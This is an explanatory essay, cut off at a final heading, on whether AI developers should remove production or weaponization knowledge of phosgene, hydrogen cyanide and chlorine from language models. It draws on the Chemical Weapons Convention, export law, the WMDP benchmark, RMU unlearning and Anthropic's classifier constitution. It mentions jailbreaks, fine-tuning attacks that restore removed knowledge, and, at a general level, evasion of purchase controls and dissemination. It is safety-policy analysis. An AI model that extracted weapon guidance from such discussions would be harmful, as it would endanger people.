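# Production chemistry or weaponization knowledge: what to remove from language models

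## Three industrial chemicals, weapons law and knowledge removal

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. These usually include textbooks, patents, safety manuals and histories, so the model learns a good deal of chemistry, some of which could help someone hurt others. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They can also try to produce a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, but then they have to decide which knowledge that is.

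Deciding what to remove looks fairly easy for nerve agents such as sarin, since almost nobody has a peaceful reason to make them. It is harder for toxic industrial chemicals, the poisonous substances that firms make and trade for ordinary use. Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and chlorine are in this group, and all three have killed people as weapons. Production knowledge covers how people synthesize, purify, store and handle each chemical. Weaponization knowledge covers how people use it to cause harm: dissemination, munitions, estimating casualties from a dose, and targeting. A developer can try to remove either kind of knowledge, or can leave both in place and control what users do with the model.

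### The three chemicals

Phosgene is an intermediate, a substance that chemical plants make to turn into something else. Most of it goes into polyurethane foam, used in mattresses and building insulation, and polycarbonate, the clear plastic of safety glasses and car headlights. Makers of pesticides and medicines use smaller amounts. Both sides used phosgene in the First World War, and historians usually attribute most of that war's gas deaths to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, lists phosgene in its guide *What is a Chemical Weapon?* as a choking agent, which injures the lungs.

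Hydrogen cyanide is used to make nylon, acrylic plastics and the cyanide salts that gold mines use to extract gold from ore. It has also long been used as a fumigant against insects and rats. The French army used it as a weapon in the First World War. Nazi Germany later used a commercial fumigant based on it to murder people on a vast scale in extermination camps. This is perhaps the clearest case of an ordinary commercial product becoming a weapon because of its users' intent. The OPCW guide classes hydrogen cyanide as a blood agent, meaning it stops the body's cells from using oxygen.

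Chlorine is the most widely used of the three. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with it, and chemical firms use it to make PVC, solvents, bleaches and many other products. The world produces, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to *What is a chemical weapon?*, an April 2018 blog post from The Trench. The German army began large-scale gas warfare with chlorine in 1915. A century later, chlorine was used in the Syrian civil war, where OPCW investigators have attributed several chlorine attacks to government forces.

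Military planners had grouped phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and chlorine together well before that. In 1998 a British, American and Canadian task force included all three in a table of 21 high-hazard industrial chemicals, which Pearson reprints in *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* (2006). The task force looked for chemicals that are present in sufficient quantity in the area of concern, are toxic enough when inhaled, and normally exist in a state that people can inhale, and it did not consider how hard they are to make.

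### What counts as a chemical weapon

Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states concluded in 1993 and which entered into force in 1997, each member state undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Nearly everything then depends on what a chemical weapon is. Article II, in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official text, gives a definition in three parts, which apply "together or separately":

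- toxic chemicals and their precursors (the substances from which people make them), except where the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose;
- munitions and devices that their makers "specifically designed" to kill or injure by releasing such chemicals;
- equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with employing such munitions and devices.

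The word "separately" means that an empty gas shell and the chemical intended for it are each a chemical weapon, even if the owner keeps them in different buildings.

Lawyers call the rule in the first part the general purpose criterion. The Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. This definition covers a great many substances, including some household products, so the criterion separates them by what their holders intend. The Convention permits four kinds of purpose: peaceful ones such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control. It has no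 matching list of forbidden purposes. The Trench points out that toxic chemicals are prohibited by default, unless they are intended for a permitted purpose.

Chlorine is a toxic chemical, so a cylinder of it at a waterworks is legally a chemical weapon unless an exception applies. The exception applies if the chlorine is for disinfection, which is a peaceful purpose, and the amount on site is about what a waterworks of that size needs. If someone takes the cylinder in order to injure people, it becomes a chemical weapon in law, although the chlorine itself has not changed. Inspectors cannot observe intentions, but the clause on types and quantities lets them check whether stocks fit the stated use. A firm that holds far more of a chemical than its claimed peaceful use could consume would need to explain the excess.

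The Convention also has three schedules, or lists, of chemicals that are subject to declaration and inspection. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no permitted use, such as nerve agents. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that have served as weapons, or that pose a risk for some other reason, and that industry may well make in large commercial quantities. It includes thirteen precursors and four toxic chemicals, two of which are phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

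Chlorine is in none of the schedules, although its history as a weapon and its enormous output make it look like a natural candidate for Schedule 3 under the published guidelines. According to The Trench, negotiators left it out because none of them in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed that anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again, and because the volumes in trade would have overwhelmed any inspection system. Chlorine can still be a chemical weapon, though its omission has caused some confusion on this point. A note at the head of the schedules states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", and the general purpose criterion applies to chlorine as it does to every other chemical.

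Article II of the Convention also defines a "chemical weapons production facility", which member states must declare and then destroy or, in some cases, convert. The definition covers plants for making Schedule 1 chemicals, plants for making other chemicals that have weapons potential and practically no permitted use, and any facility for filling chemical weapons. An ordinary phosgene plant falls outside it because phosgene has large permitted uses, but a line that loads phosgene into munitions falls inside it. For chemicals like phosgene, the drafters accepted manufacture as normal industry, subject to declaration and inspection, and treated filling as the mark of a weapons programme. This gives only limited support for drawing the line at weaponization, because the drafters could rely on inspectors, declarations and national police forces to monitor the chemicals they left in circulation,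 and the developer of a language model has none of these.

Even with that machinery, the criterion is hard to enforce. Pearson quotes the chemical weapons scholar Julian Perry Robinson, who warned in 2000 that the OPCW's staff are "sighted only towards" the chemicals and families of chemicals in the schedules. Each member state's authorities are responsible for applying the criterion to everything else. Pearson also quotes the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which said in 2003 that some unlisted chemicals could do serious harm wherever regulators draw the line, and that any inspection system states can accept and afford will leave some risk of this sort.

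### From chemicals to texts

Article II covers chemicals, munitions and equipment, but not documents. Knowledge has only a minor place in the Convention. Article I forbids member states to assist anyone, "in any way", in a prohibited activity, which presumably includes giving technical advice. The preamble, by contrast, expresses a wish to promote the exchange of scientific and technical information about chemistry for permitted purposes. The distinction again depends on purpose, and it would be convenient if a developer could apply the same test to training documents.

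The criterion works, to the extent that it does, because a stock of chemicals has a holder and a quantity, and because peaceful use consumes it. Phosgene that has been used to make foam is no longer available to anyone. A text has no single holder or meaningful quantity, and reading it does not use it up. Thousands of people may read the same chapter on the safe storage of hydrogen cyanide, including plant operators, fire services that plan for leaks, regulators, students and conceivably a thief. A text also has no equivalent of an implausibly large stock. The level of detail is probably the closest thing, but a plant operator often needs more detail than an attacker does.

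A developer who filters documents before training cannot judge them by the user's purpose, because the model has no users yet. The author's purpose is not a reliable guide either, since the author of a safety manual cannot control who reads it. Judging by the typical reader would allow almost all industrial chemistry, because almost all of its readers are harmless. Judging by the worst imaginable reader would exclude most of it, including warning labels. Once the model is in use, the developer can at least see each question, and perhaps know something about the customer asking it.

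The second and third parts of the definition apply better to knowledge. Inspectors can often tell from a device's construction what it was designed for, and the purpose of some documents is similarly clear. A manual on filling gas munitions, for example, has few innocent uses. This is much of the reason weaponization knowledge is an appealing place to draw the boundary. But protection against chemical weapons is a permitted purpose, and the people who design gas masks, prepare hospitals or inspect former weapons sites need to know how the weapons work.

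A list of chemical names, modeled on the schedules, would be the easiest rule to apply because a computer can quickly search for a word like "phosgene". But it would also remove texts on plastics engineering and military history. A list copied from the schedules would miss chlorine, and adding chlorine would remove guides to swimming pool maintenance.

### How developers remove knowledge

During training, a language model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a passage. A training program compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that produced the prediction. After an immense number of these adjustments, the model's predictions reflect much of what the training documents contain. What the model has learned about phosgene is spread across many weights, most of which also affect its predictions about other subjects,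 so an engineer can't look up an entry for phosgene and delete it.

Refusal training, the usual safeguard, teaches the model to decline certain requests but leaves that knowledge in place. Some users get around it with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks. Removal means any method that leaves the model without the knowledge, so that even a successful jailbreak can't extract it.

Data filtering means leaving selected documents, or selected words within them, out of the training data so that the model never learns from them. The developer must choose what to leave out before an expensive training run and can correct a bad choice only by training again. Filtering also has no effect on text the model receives later. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an attacker may put the missing information back through fine-tuning, a shorter round of additional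 training on new documents.

In unlearning, the developer changes the weights of a finished model so that it loses selected knowledge. Some other methods act during training, by steering hazardous material into a part of the network that the developer can later delete. An unlearning method needs examples of what to remove, called the forget set, and usually examples of what to keep, called the retain set. Whoever assembles the forget set has to judge where the hazard lies. For biology, Li and colleagues built theirs from the research papers that experts had used to write the test questions. For computer security, they searched a public code repository by keyword, had a language model score each passage for usable offensive detail, and kept only the highest-scoring passages.

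Their own method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), shows how the two sets work against each other. As a model processes a text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use to produce an answer. RMU picks one layer and adjusts the weights to make the following total, L, as small as possible:

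L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = the average, over tokens t in the forget set, of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = the average, over tokens t in the retain set, of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

Here h_old(t) are the activations of the original model and h_new(t) are those of the model being modified. u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push along it. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. Making the first term small pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless target, which leaves later layers with little useful information. Making the second term small keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values. The developer sets α, and a higher value better protects the model's other abilities but weakens the forgetting.

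The retain set protects only knowledge that resembles its contents. For biology and computer security, Li and colleagues collected harmless text from the same field as the forget set, but RMU worked better when the two sets were quite different, because closely related text tended to teach the model again what it had just lost. They settled on general encyclopedia articles, so the procedure does not specifically protect neighbouring science.

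Removing hazardous knowledge from a model tends to damage its knowledge of neighbouring science. Two bodies of knowledge are entangled when removing one also damages the other, as would be expected if the model relies on the same internal machinery for both. The harmless ability lost as a side effect is called collateral loss, and researchers measure it with ordinary examination questions before and after the removal. Li and colleagues saw it in biology, where the model lost knowledge of introductory virology along with the hazardous material. Filtering can also cause collateral loss, because dropping a document for one dangerous paragraph removes its harmless pages too.

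The choice between removing production knowledge and removing weaponization knowledge depends heavily on how entangled they are with each other and with the rest of chemistry. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments, writing that they were less certain for chemistry that the benefits would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

### The categories of WMDP-Chem

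The same paper introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, computer security and chemistry. WMDP-Chem has only about 400 questions, but its categories are a useful check on any plan to divide hazardous chemistry into production chemistry and weaponization knowledge.

Li and colleagues derived the categories from a threat model, an account of what an attacker would have to do. The model covers both explosives and chemical weapons and has five stages: procuring materials, synthesizing the weapon, purifying and validating the product, transporting it, and deploying it. They assume that the attacker must go unnoticed by police and regulators at every stage, and so works outside a regulated laboratory and cannot rely on the large chemical suppliers, which makes several stages harder. The model suits agents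 that must be made in secret better than it suits the three industrial chemicals, for which a legal industry has already carried out the middle stages.

The sorting below follows from the earlier definitions of production and weaponization knowledge. Li and colleagues did not divide their categories this way.

| WMDP-Chem category | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Neither |
| Synthesis | Production knowledge |
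| Sourcing and procurement | Neither |
| Purification | Production knowledge |
| Analysis and verification | Production knowledge |
| Deployment mechanisms | Weaponization knowledge |
| Bypassing detection | Neither |
| Miscellaneous | Neither |

A few of these placements are debatable. Analysis is grouped with production because every chemical plant checks the identity and purity of what it makes. Procurement comes before production, but a looser definition of production could include it. Li and colleagues treat bypassing detection as a branch of deployment, but much of it concerns concealment at earlier stages, and a smuggler of harmless goods would want some of the same knowledge. The miscellaneous category includes how people are likely to respond to an attack, which defenders need to know.

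Half of the categories fall outside both bodies of knowledge, for different reasons. General knowledge is ordinary science that production and weaponization both draw on, and removing it would do the widest damage. Procurement and evasion are closer to crime than to chemistry. A developer could remove or keep them under either boundary, and would have to decide about them separately. No category is devoted to casualty estimation, to targeting, or to storage and handling, which takes up a large share of what industry writes about these three chemicals.

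Developers who accept that some control is necessary can take one of three positions. They can remove production knowledge, arguing that an attacker who cannot make or handle the chemical has nothing to turn into a weapon. They can remove only weaponization knowledge, arguing that industry, medicine and safety work depend on production chemistry, while few honest users need to know how to harm people with chemicals. Or they can remove neither and control use through refusals, monitoring and access checks, arguing that the user's purpose makes a chemical a weapon and cannot be found in the text.

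## The case for removing production knowledge

The argument for removing production knowledge starts with the secretive attacker in Li and colleagues' threat model, who has to make the agent alone and cannot attack if the chemistry fails. This argument is strong for nerve agents. Extending it to phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and chlorine requires combining arguments from writing on export law and AI safeguards. None of the works cited below argues that a developer should remove production knowledge of industrial chemicals from a model.

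### Why start with production

A chemical attack has several stages, and the attacker has to complete all of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, assumes this in its simplified model of how AI systems help non-experts. If the assumption holds, a developer could in principle block an attack by reliably blocking any one stage.

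Removing production knowledge should reduce the chance that an attack happens at all, whereas removing weaponization knowledge may only reduce the number of casualties. An attacker who makes the wrong substance, or is poisoned while making it, has nothing to disperse, but one who disperses a real agent badly may still injure people. This argument holds only if the attacker has no other way to get the agent.

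Production chemistry is already in libraries, but proponents of removal can reasonably argue that a language model could help a non-expert more than a textbook does. Sharma and colleagues think an AI system gives a non-expert significant help only if its answers are reliable, detailed and specific, and it can help with the vast majority of the questions that come up. Reliability matters because non-experts usually can't check scientific claims. A textbook may be accurate and detailed, but it describes a process that works, and it can't help a reader whose own attempt has gone wrong. Proponents can therefore accept that textbooks will stay available and still object to a model that knows the same material and can keep answering a reader's questions about it.

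Production knowledge also looks easier to define than weaponization knowledge. The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), a handbook for complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention, tells a company to begin by listing every chemical on its site with its systematic name, formula and Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) registry number. The company then compares its list with the Convention's schedules. A developer could similarly search training documents for the names and numbers, flag the passages that also describe a synthesis or purification, and publish the rule so that an outsider could repeat the search. Weaponization knowledge has no comparable register, and much of its vocabulary comes from meteorology, ventilation and crop spraying.

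Names and numbers are imperfect ways to identify chemicals. The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) identifies 91 chemical weapons precursors by name and CAS number, but a technical note warns that the numbers are not always unique identifiers, because some forms of a listed chemical, and mixtures that contain it, have different ones. The group therefore controls all chemicals with the same structural formula as a listed one, regardless of name. A customs officer with a sample or a specification can apply that rule, but it is harder to apply to prose, where an author may use a trade name or a wartime code name, or write only "the gas". The problem is probably manageable for three substances.

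### What export law controls

Governments have restricted production know-how for decades, which gives proponents of removing it from language models a precedent. The Australia Group is an informal association of governments that coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Its *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) covers reactors, storage tanks, pumps, valves and other plant equipment, which it specifies mainly by size and construction material. It also covers technology, defined as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

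This information can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training, instruction and consulting. A language model is closer to technical assistance when it answers one question after another and adjusts its advice to what the user reports, as a consultant would.

The US Export Administration Regulations (eCFR, current) have separate entries for certain chemicals and the technology to produce them. Under entry 1C355, an exporter needs a licence to send phosgene or hydrogen cyanide to a state outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, unless the importing government issues an end-use certificate. Entry 1E355 requires a licence to send production technology for the same two chemicals to states outside the Convention, with exceptions for Israel and Taiwan. It has no exception for end-use certificates, so in that respect the rule for the technology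 is stricter than the rule for the chemicals. Both entries go back to a rule in the Federal Register (1999) that put the Convention's trade requirements into US law.

Chlorine is in neither the entry for chemicals nor the entry for production technology. Chloropicrin, a toxic chemical in Schedule 3, is in the first but not the second. So the drafters did not simply copy the schedule when they decided which production technology to list, and a developer could likewise decide substance by substance what knowledge to remove.

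The precedent is weaker than it looks, however. These entries apply to few destinations, since the Convention already had 181 member states by 2006, according to the *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme*. They were designed to keep chemicals and know-how from governments outside the treaty, and they do little to restrict a private person in a member state. Within the United States, *Part 714* of the rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires a site that makes more than a set tonnage of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year to declare it, but allows the site to keep making it.

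The Australia Group exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum that a patent application has to disclose from its technology controls. These exemptions roughly cover textbooks, journal articles and patents, which are a large part of what a model learns its chemistry from. Proponents of removal can answer that governments exempt published information because they cannot recall it, while a developer can leave a document out of the training data without taking it away from anyone. That is a fair answer, but it is an argument for going well beyond export law, so export law gives it little support as a precedent.

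It is also unclear how far the group's controls apply to the three chemicals. None of them is on the precursor list. The technology controls also cover "CW agents", but the equipment list does not define the term, so national authorities have to decide whether it includes phosgene shipped to a foam factory.

Governments have restricted both production and weaponization knowledge without having to choose between them, and export law does not favor either one. US arms regulations separately control technical data on military chemical agents (eCFR).

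### Anthropic's example constitution

Sharma and colleagues provide a more recent precedent for language models. They trained classifiers, separate models that check a user's questions and the main model's answers and block harmful ones. This controls use without removing the main model's knowledge, but someone still has to define harmful chemistry. They defined it in a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language. A language model wrote sample questions and answers for each category in the constitution, and the classifiers learned from them. A developer could use the same categories to label training documents for removal.

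The paper's appendix prints an example constitution for chemical weapons. For any chemical in Schedule 1, it counts four topics as harmful:

- acquisition, which includes making precursors, ordering controlled chemicals and diverting them from laboratories;
- production, which includes synthesis, purification and scaling up;
- formulation, meaning preparation of the agent for dissemination;
- weaponization and delivery, which runs from keeping the agent stable to targeting and logistics.

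Another rule covers ways around export controls, suppliers' restrictions and order screening. A parenthesis in the phrase on export controls mentions "all chemical agents", but the rule's final words limit the whole rule to chemicals in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2. Two short entries, on access to chemical laboratories and on the location of chemical research, don't mention a schedule.

Sharma and colleagues restrict both production and weaponization knowledge for Schedule 1 chemicals, but only information on evading controls for Schedule 2. The paper gives no reason for the difference, but civil use would explain it. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, lists flame retardants and inks as examples of small-scale civil uses of Schedule 2 chemicals. A rule against all discussion of how to make these chemicals would affect honest manufacturers, while a rule against evading controls mostly would not.

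None of the three industrial chemicals is in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2, so the example's harmful categories, as worded, do not cover questions about making them or turning them into weapons. A classifier trained on these rules might still block some weaponization questions, because it could generalize from similar questions about nerve agents, but the rules do not require it to.

The paired list of harmless topics also supports removing production knowledge. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers performed better when they also had examples of what to allow. The chemistry examples include common industrial processes, polymers and plastics, water purification, metallurgy, and the safe handling and storage of everyday chemicals. These topics cover most of the ordinary uses of phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and chlorine. The entries mostly concern "explaining" or "discussing" the chemistry,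 so it is unclear whether a request for detailed chemical plant instructions would count as harmless. The list also allows "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons".

Other entries on the harmless list, such as purifying natural gas and evading export controls for animals, have nothing to do with chemical weapons but share some of their vocabulary. Evading export controls is not harmless, but this classifier should let the animal case pass because it does not involve chemical weapons. These entries are presumably there to stop the classifier from reacting to words like "purification" or "controls" alone. They give some support to the idea that a named chemical marks the boundary better than a named activity. But a classifier that relies on names will miss any chemical that nobody has listed, whatever the user wants to do with it.

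The example shows that one group of safety researchers, when they had to write the line down, drew it at chemicals with little or no large-scale industry behind them. It may not describe what Anthropic's products allow. Sharma and colleagues used it to train one set of classifiers for automated tests, but the earlier prototype they offered to outside testers used a different constitution, and they withheld some details of their method for security.

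### Three chemicals that are on sale

The argument from necessity holds only for agents that an attacker cannot buy. Chlorine is the clearest exception because its market is so large. Hydrogen cyanide and phosgene are harder to buy, since chemical plants use much of what they make on the same site, so less of it travels, and a stranger with no business history would have trouble placing an order. But many places still have legal stocks, which a person can get by deception, by theft or by already working there. Blocking production then closes only one of several ways to get the agent. The record of past attacks would show how often attackers have used the others.

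The second difficulty is that making these chemicals is textbook industrial chemistry. School courses explain where chlorine comes from, and university courses in chemical engineering cover all three. The reply about the tireless tutor still applies, but it is weaker here than for nerve agents. A model that keeps its general chemistry and engineering can probably work out much of a simple, well-known process, and a user can paste the textbook chapter into the conversation. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove much of the general knowledge around the process, which few proponents would want.

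The case for removing knowledge of storage and handling is stronger. Someone who has stolen a cylinder of toxic gas does not need to know how to make it, but does need to know how to move and store it without being killed. Removing handling knowledge might stop the thief, but the model would also be unable to tell plant operators, lorry drivers and fire crews how to store the gas safely or what to do about a leak. The example constitution counts safe handling of everyday chemicals as harmless, which seems right, but phosgene and hydrogen cyanide are not everyday chemicals in most homes.

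Searching for these three chemicals by name catches too much harmless text. Also requiring a word for synthesis would not help much, because chlorine is used in so many industrial processes. Such a rule would be bad even though an auditor could confirm that the developer had followed it exactly.

For these reasons, it is hard to defend the broad version, in which a developer removes everything about how the three chemicals are made and handled. That would certainly make the model much less useful to ordinary users, and it would close a route that attackers may not need.

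### The narrow version

A proponent of removal can leave the chemistry of regulated plants in the model and target only two narrower kinds of knowledge. The first is improvised production, meaning how to make the chemical outside a regulated site with makeshift equipment or materials sold for another purpose. The second is evasion of purchase controls, meaning how to deceive suppliers or avoid the licences and checks required to buy a restricted chemical. This position is also a reconstruction, combining Li and colleagues' assumption that the attacker works outside regulated laboratories with Sharma and colleagues' rule against evasion, and applying both to chemicals that are not the main focus of either paper.

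Also removing knowledge of how to evade sellers' checks makes the position more coherent, though this is not strictly production knowledge. Removing both covers an attacker who makes the agent because nobody will sell it, and one who gets it by lying to a seller. It does not cover someone who buys the agent openly, steals it or has access through a job.

Removing this knowledge would affect few legitimate users. A polyurethane plant doesn't need instructions for making phosgene in a shed, and an honest buyer can follow the purchasing rules without knowing how to evade them. Forensic chemists, customs officers and compliance staff at chemical suppliers are among the few people with good reasons to know these things, and they could get the information from colleagues or from a model with restricted access.

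The narrow version is much harder to audit, though, because improvised and industrial production involve the same chemicals and often the same reactions, so a search for names can't tell them apart. They differ in equipment, scale and setting, and a person or model has to read each passage to judge it. Some passages will be hard to classify, such as public safety warnings not to mix certain household cleaning products because the mixture gives off toxic gas. Such a warning is, in a sense, information about improvised production, but any sensible rule would have to keep it.

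Advice on evading controls is also hard to separate from legitimate information. A compliance guide explains which chemicals need a licence, which mixtures fall under a different rule and who is exempt, and a reader could use all of this to look for gaps. Entry 1C355 in the eCFR includes such details because exporters need to know where a rule stops in order to obey it. A developer would have to keep the text of the rules and remove advice on defeating them. That distinction is easier to state than the one between industrial and improvised chemistry, since the purpose of advice on deceiving a supplier is usually clear. Extending the example constitution's evasion rule to Schedule 3 would take a few extra words and would cover phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, but chlorine would have to be added by name.

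Removing texts on improvised production may achieve little, because a model that fully understands the industrial process may be able to adapt it to a smaller and cruder setting without having read a text that does so. The developer would then have to choose again between removing the industrial chemistry and accepting the risk. Whether a model can make this adaptation depends on its general ability in chemistry, which has been improving, so a narrow removal that worked on one model might fail on its successor. Removing knowledge of evasion is less vulnerable to this problem, because evasion relies partly on facts about suppliers and their checks that a model cannot derive from chemistry.

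The narrow version seems to keep a modest part of the original case. It still holds that attackers need a source for the agent, but only those who cannot buy or steal it, and it gives up the clean list of names. It is most persuasive for phosgene, the hardest of the three to obtain on the open market, and least persuasive for chlorine. Of its two halves, evasion looks like the better target for removal, because honest users would lose little and the model is less able to fill the gap by reasoning. Removing either half would make no difference to an attacker who already has the chemical and wants to know how to hurt people with it.

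## The case for removing weaponization knowledge

Proponents of the second position would remove only the knowledge that helps someone use a chemical as a weapon. Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and chlorine can all be bought or stolen, so possession does little to distinguish an attacker from a legitimate customer. The two differ in what they do with the chemical. The model would keep the chemistry that plant operators, students and safety inspectors rely on.

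### Harmful use as the dividing step

Pearson gives a reason to expect attackers to turn to ordinary industrial chemicals. Most states that sought chemical weapons wanted them for retaliation, so they needed weapons that would survive long storage. He argues that Iraq wanted weapons to use at a time of its own choosing, so it did not need agents that keep for years and could use toxic chemicals that were easier to obtain. He thinks the same is true of terrorists. This argument is about incentives and would need support from the record of attacks. If it is right, the chemicals an attacker is most likely to choose are the ones for which production knowledge matters least.

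Proponents can accept that production knowledge is the better target for nerve agents, because removing it might prevent an attack altogether. But when a chemical is on sale, removing knowledge from a model can't stop an attacker from getting it, so a developer can mainly hope to make an attack less deadly. Some people might also give up if they could not work out how to cause serious harm, although this is speculative.

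Removing weaponization knowledge also seems to harm honest users less than removing production chemistry. Plastics engineers, water companies and pest controllers have no use for knowledge of gas munitions. The few people who do need it, such as inspectors and designers of protective equipment, mostly work for institutions that have their own documents.

Industry, universities and regulators have written about these three chemicals for more than a century, in patents, textbooks, safety sheets and operating manuals. The literature on using them as weapons is almost certainly much smaller, even including military histories. A developer who filters out only that literature therefore loses fewer harmless pages, and one who uses unlearning has a smaller forget set to assemble. This advantage is more certain for filtering than for unlearning, because even a small forget set can cause a lot of collateral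 loss.

A rule about weaponization also doesn't need a list of chemicals. According to Pearson, an international task force agreed in 2003 that some 5,000 chemicals needed a risk assessment. A developer who removes production knowledge has to decide which of them to include, and will probably miss some. Instructions for hurting people with a chemical are objectionable whatever the chemical, and the general purpose criterion covers unlisted chemicals in much the same way.

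This last argument assumes that a developer can recognize weaponization knowledge from its content, which is reasonable for only some of that knowledge.

### The four parts and their civil counterparts

Each of the four parts of weaponization knowledge has some civilian counterpart. Judging by subject matter alone, munitions look easiest to separate from harmless knowledge, followed by targeting, dissemination and dose-to-casualty estimation.

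| Part | Nearest civil fields | How separable it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | Almost none; disposal of old weapons | High |
| Targeting | Plant siting, emergency planning | High for attack plans, low for maps of who is at risk |
| Dissemination | Crop spraying, inhaled medicine, ventilation | Low, except for text about spreading poison on purpose |
| Dose-to-casualty estimation | Toxicology, exposure limits | Very low |

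Munitions knowledge covers how to design and fill weapons that release a toxic chemical. Hardly anyone does this for a peaceful reason. The main exception is finding and destroying old weapons, which the OPCW treats as a separate category. For instance, chemical weapons made before 1925 may be disposed of as toxic waste once the OPCW has confirmed their age. A farmer or builder who digs up a shell needs to know what it looks like and whom to call, but not how to build one, so a sensible rule would keep information about recognizing and reporting shells.

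Targeting means deciding whom to attack, and where. Planning authorities face a similar question when they decide whether to allow a school near a chemical plant, because they must consider how many people a leak could reach. Emergency planners do the same when they plan evacuations. Both groups use dispersion models, which are programs that estimate how a cloud of gas spreads. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration offer a widely used one, ALOHA, for free. The user describes a leak and the weather, and the program draws the zones where the gas may reach a chosen level of danger.

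An attacker could be interested in the same zones. But a careful reader could usually tell a text that recommends a place to attack from one that recommends where to put a fire station. Targeting ranks second because of such attack plans. A developer could not sensibly remove the underlying facts about where people live and where hazardous plants stand, because they have so many ordinary uses.

Dissemination knowledge covers how a substance spreads through air and reaches people. Farmers and aircraft operators study it to keep pesticide from drifting onto a neighbour's land. Drug companies study it so that inhalers deliver medicine to the lungs, and ventilation engineers study it to protect people in buildings from fumes and infections. According to the OPCW, choking and blood agents, the two classes that include the three industrial chemicals, disperse as gases, so the most closely related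 civil work is on ventilation and leaks rather than sprays and inhalers. A developer could remove documents about spreading poison deliberately, but the physics would remain in the model because several large industries depend on it.

Dose-to-casualty estimation is the hardest to separate. It relates the amount of a chemical that people breathe, and for how long, to the number who will be hurt or killed. Toxicologists need the first half of that relation to set any safety limit at all. The US Acute Exposure Guideline Levels, which exist for phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and chlorine, are a good example. An EPA advisory committee drafted them and the National Academies reviewed them. For each chemical and several lengths of exposure, they give three concentrations in air:

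- the first level is where people could begin to feel notable discomfort, which passes once the exposure ends;
- the second is where they could suffer lasting harm or become less able to escape;
- the third is where their lives could be in danger.

The guidelines are thresholds for the general public, including children and people with asthma. They do not give the proportion of a crowd that would die, but they are hard to separate from casualty estimates, because the committee derived its third level partly from the studies of lethal exposure on which those estimates are based. Risk analysts at chemical plants estimate expected deaths directly, because some regulators use such figures to decide what may be built nearby. A developer who removed everything that relates exposure to death would remove much of industrial toxicology and make the model worse at explaining why a leak alarm should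 be taken seriously.

### What the US Munitions List controls

US export law controls some of this knowledge in the same way as weapons. The US Munitions List sets out the goods, services and technical data that the State Department controls as military exports. Its Category XIV, given its current structure by the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016), covers chemical and biological agents and their equipment, including nerve agents, mustard agents and any equipment "specially designed" to disseminate them. The category also covers technical data directly related to the listed articles, so information about equipment for spreading sarin is controlled along with the equipment.

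A note to the paragraph on chemical agents excludes twelve substances, including chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, so this is a weaker precedent for proponents than it first appears. The paragraph also has a general clause for other agents "adapted for use in war", which covers chemicals selected or modified to cause more casualties. As worded, the note excludes the three chemicals from that clause too. The controls on dissemination equipment apply only to agents on the list, so they do not cover equipment for spreading chlorine, and the controls on related technical data do not cover it either.

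The State Department treated knowledge of how to disseminate an agent as arms only if the agent was on its list, which left out the common industrial gases. Sharma and colleagues similarly limited the weaponization rules in their example constitution to Schedule 1 chemicals. The second position requires removing weaponization knowledge for every toxic chemical, and neither precedent supports that.

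One paragraph of Category XIV, which is not tied to the list of agents, covers modelling and simulation tools for the "design, development, or employment" of chemical or biological weapons if the Defense Department paid for them. The department explained that its examples were tools that estimate the effects of chemical strikes and incidents so that planners can reduce the harm, so even here the same software serves attack and defence. ALOHA also estimates how a toxic cloud spreads, but it appears to fall outside the paragraph because coverage depends partly on who funded the tool.

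Commenters on the draft rule asked the State Department to consider the purpose of research when deciding which biological agents to control. The department refused, partly because it had long aimed to avoid controls based on intent or end use. It preferred criteria that an exporter can check, such as a physical property, a design feature or a contract. This is awkward for proponents who appeal to the Convention's concern with purpose, because officials who needed a workable rule for individual shipments left intent out of it.

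A developer could borrow the department's method and sort documents by origin. A military manual on gas munitions is easier to identify by its origin than by its vocabulary. But armies also write a great deal about protection, and Category XIV includes gas masks, filters and protective clothing. Excluding documents of military origin would remove some of what hospitals and emergency services use to prepare for an attack.

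### The 1999 law on worst-case analyses

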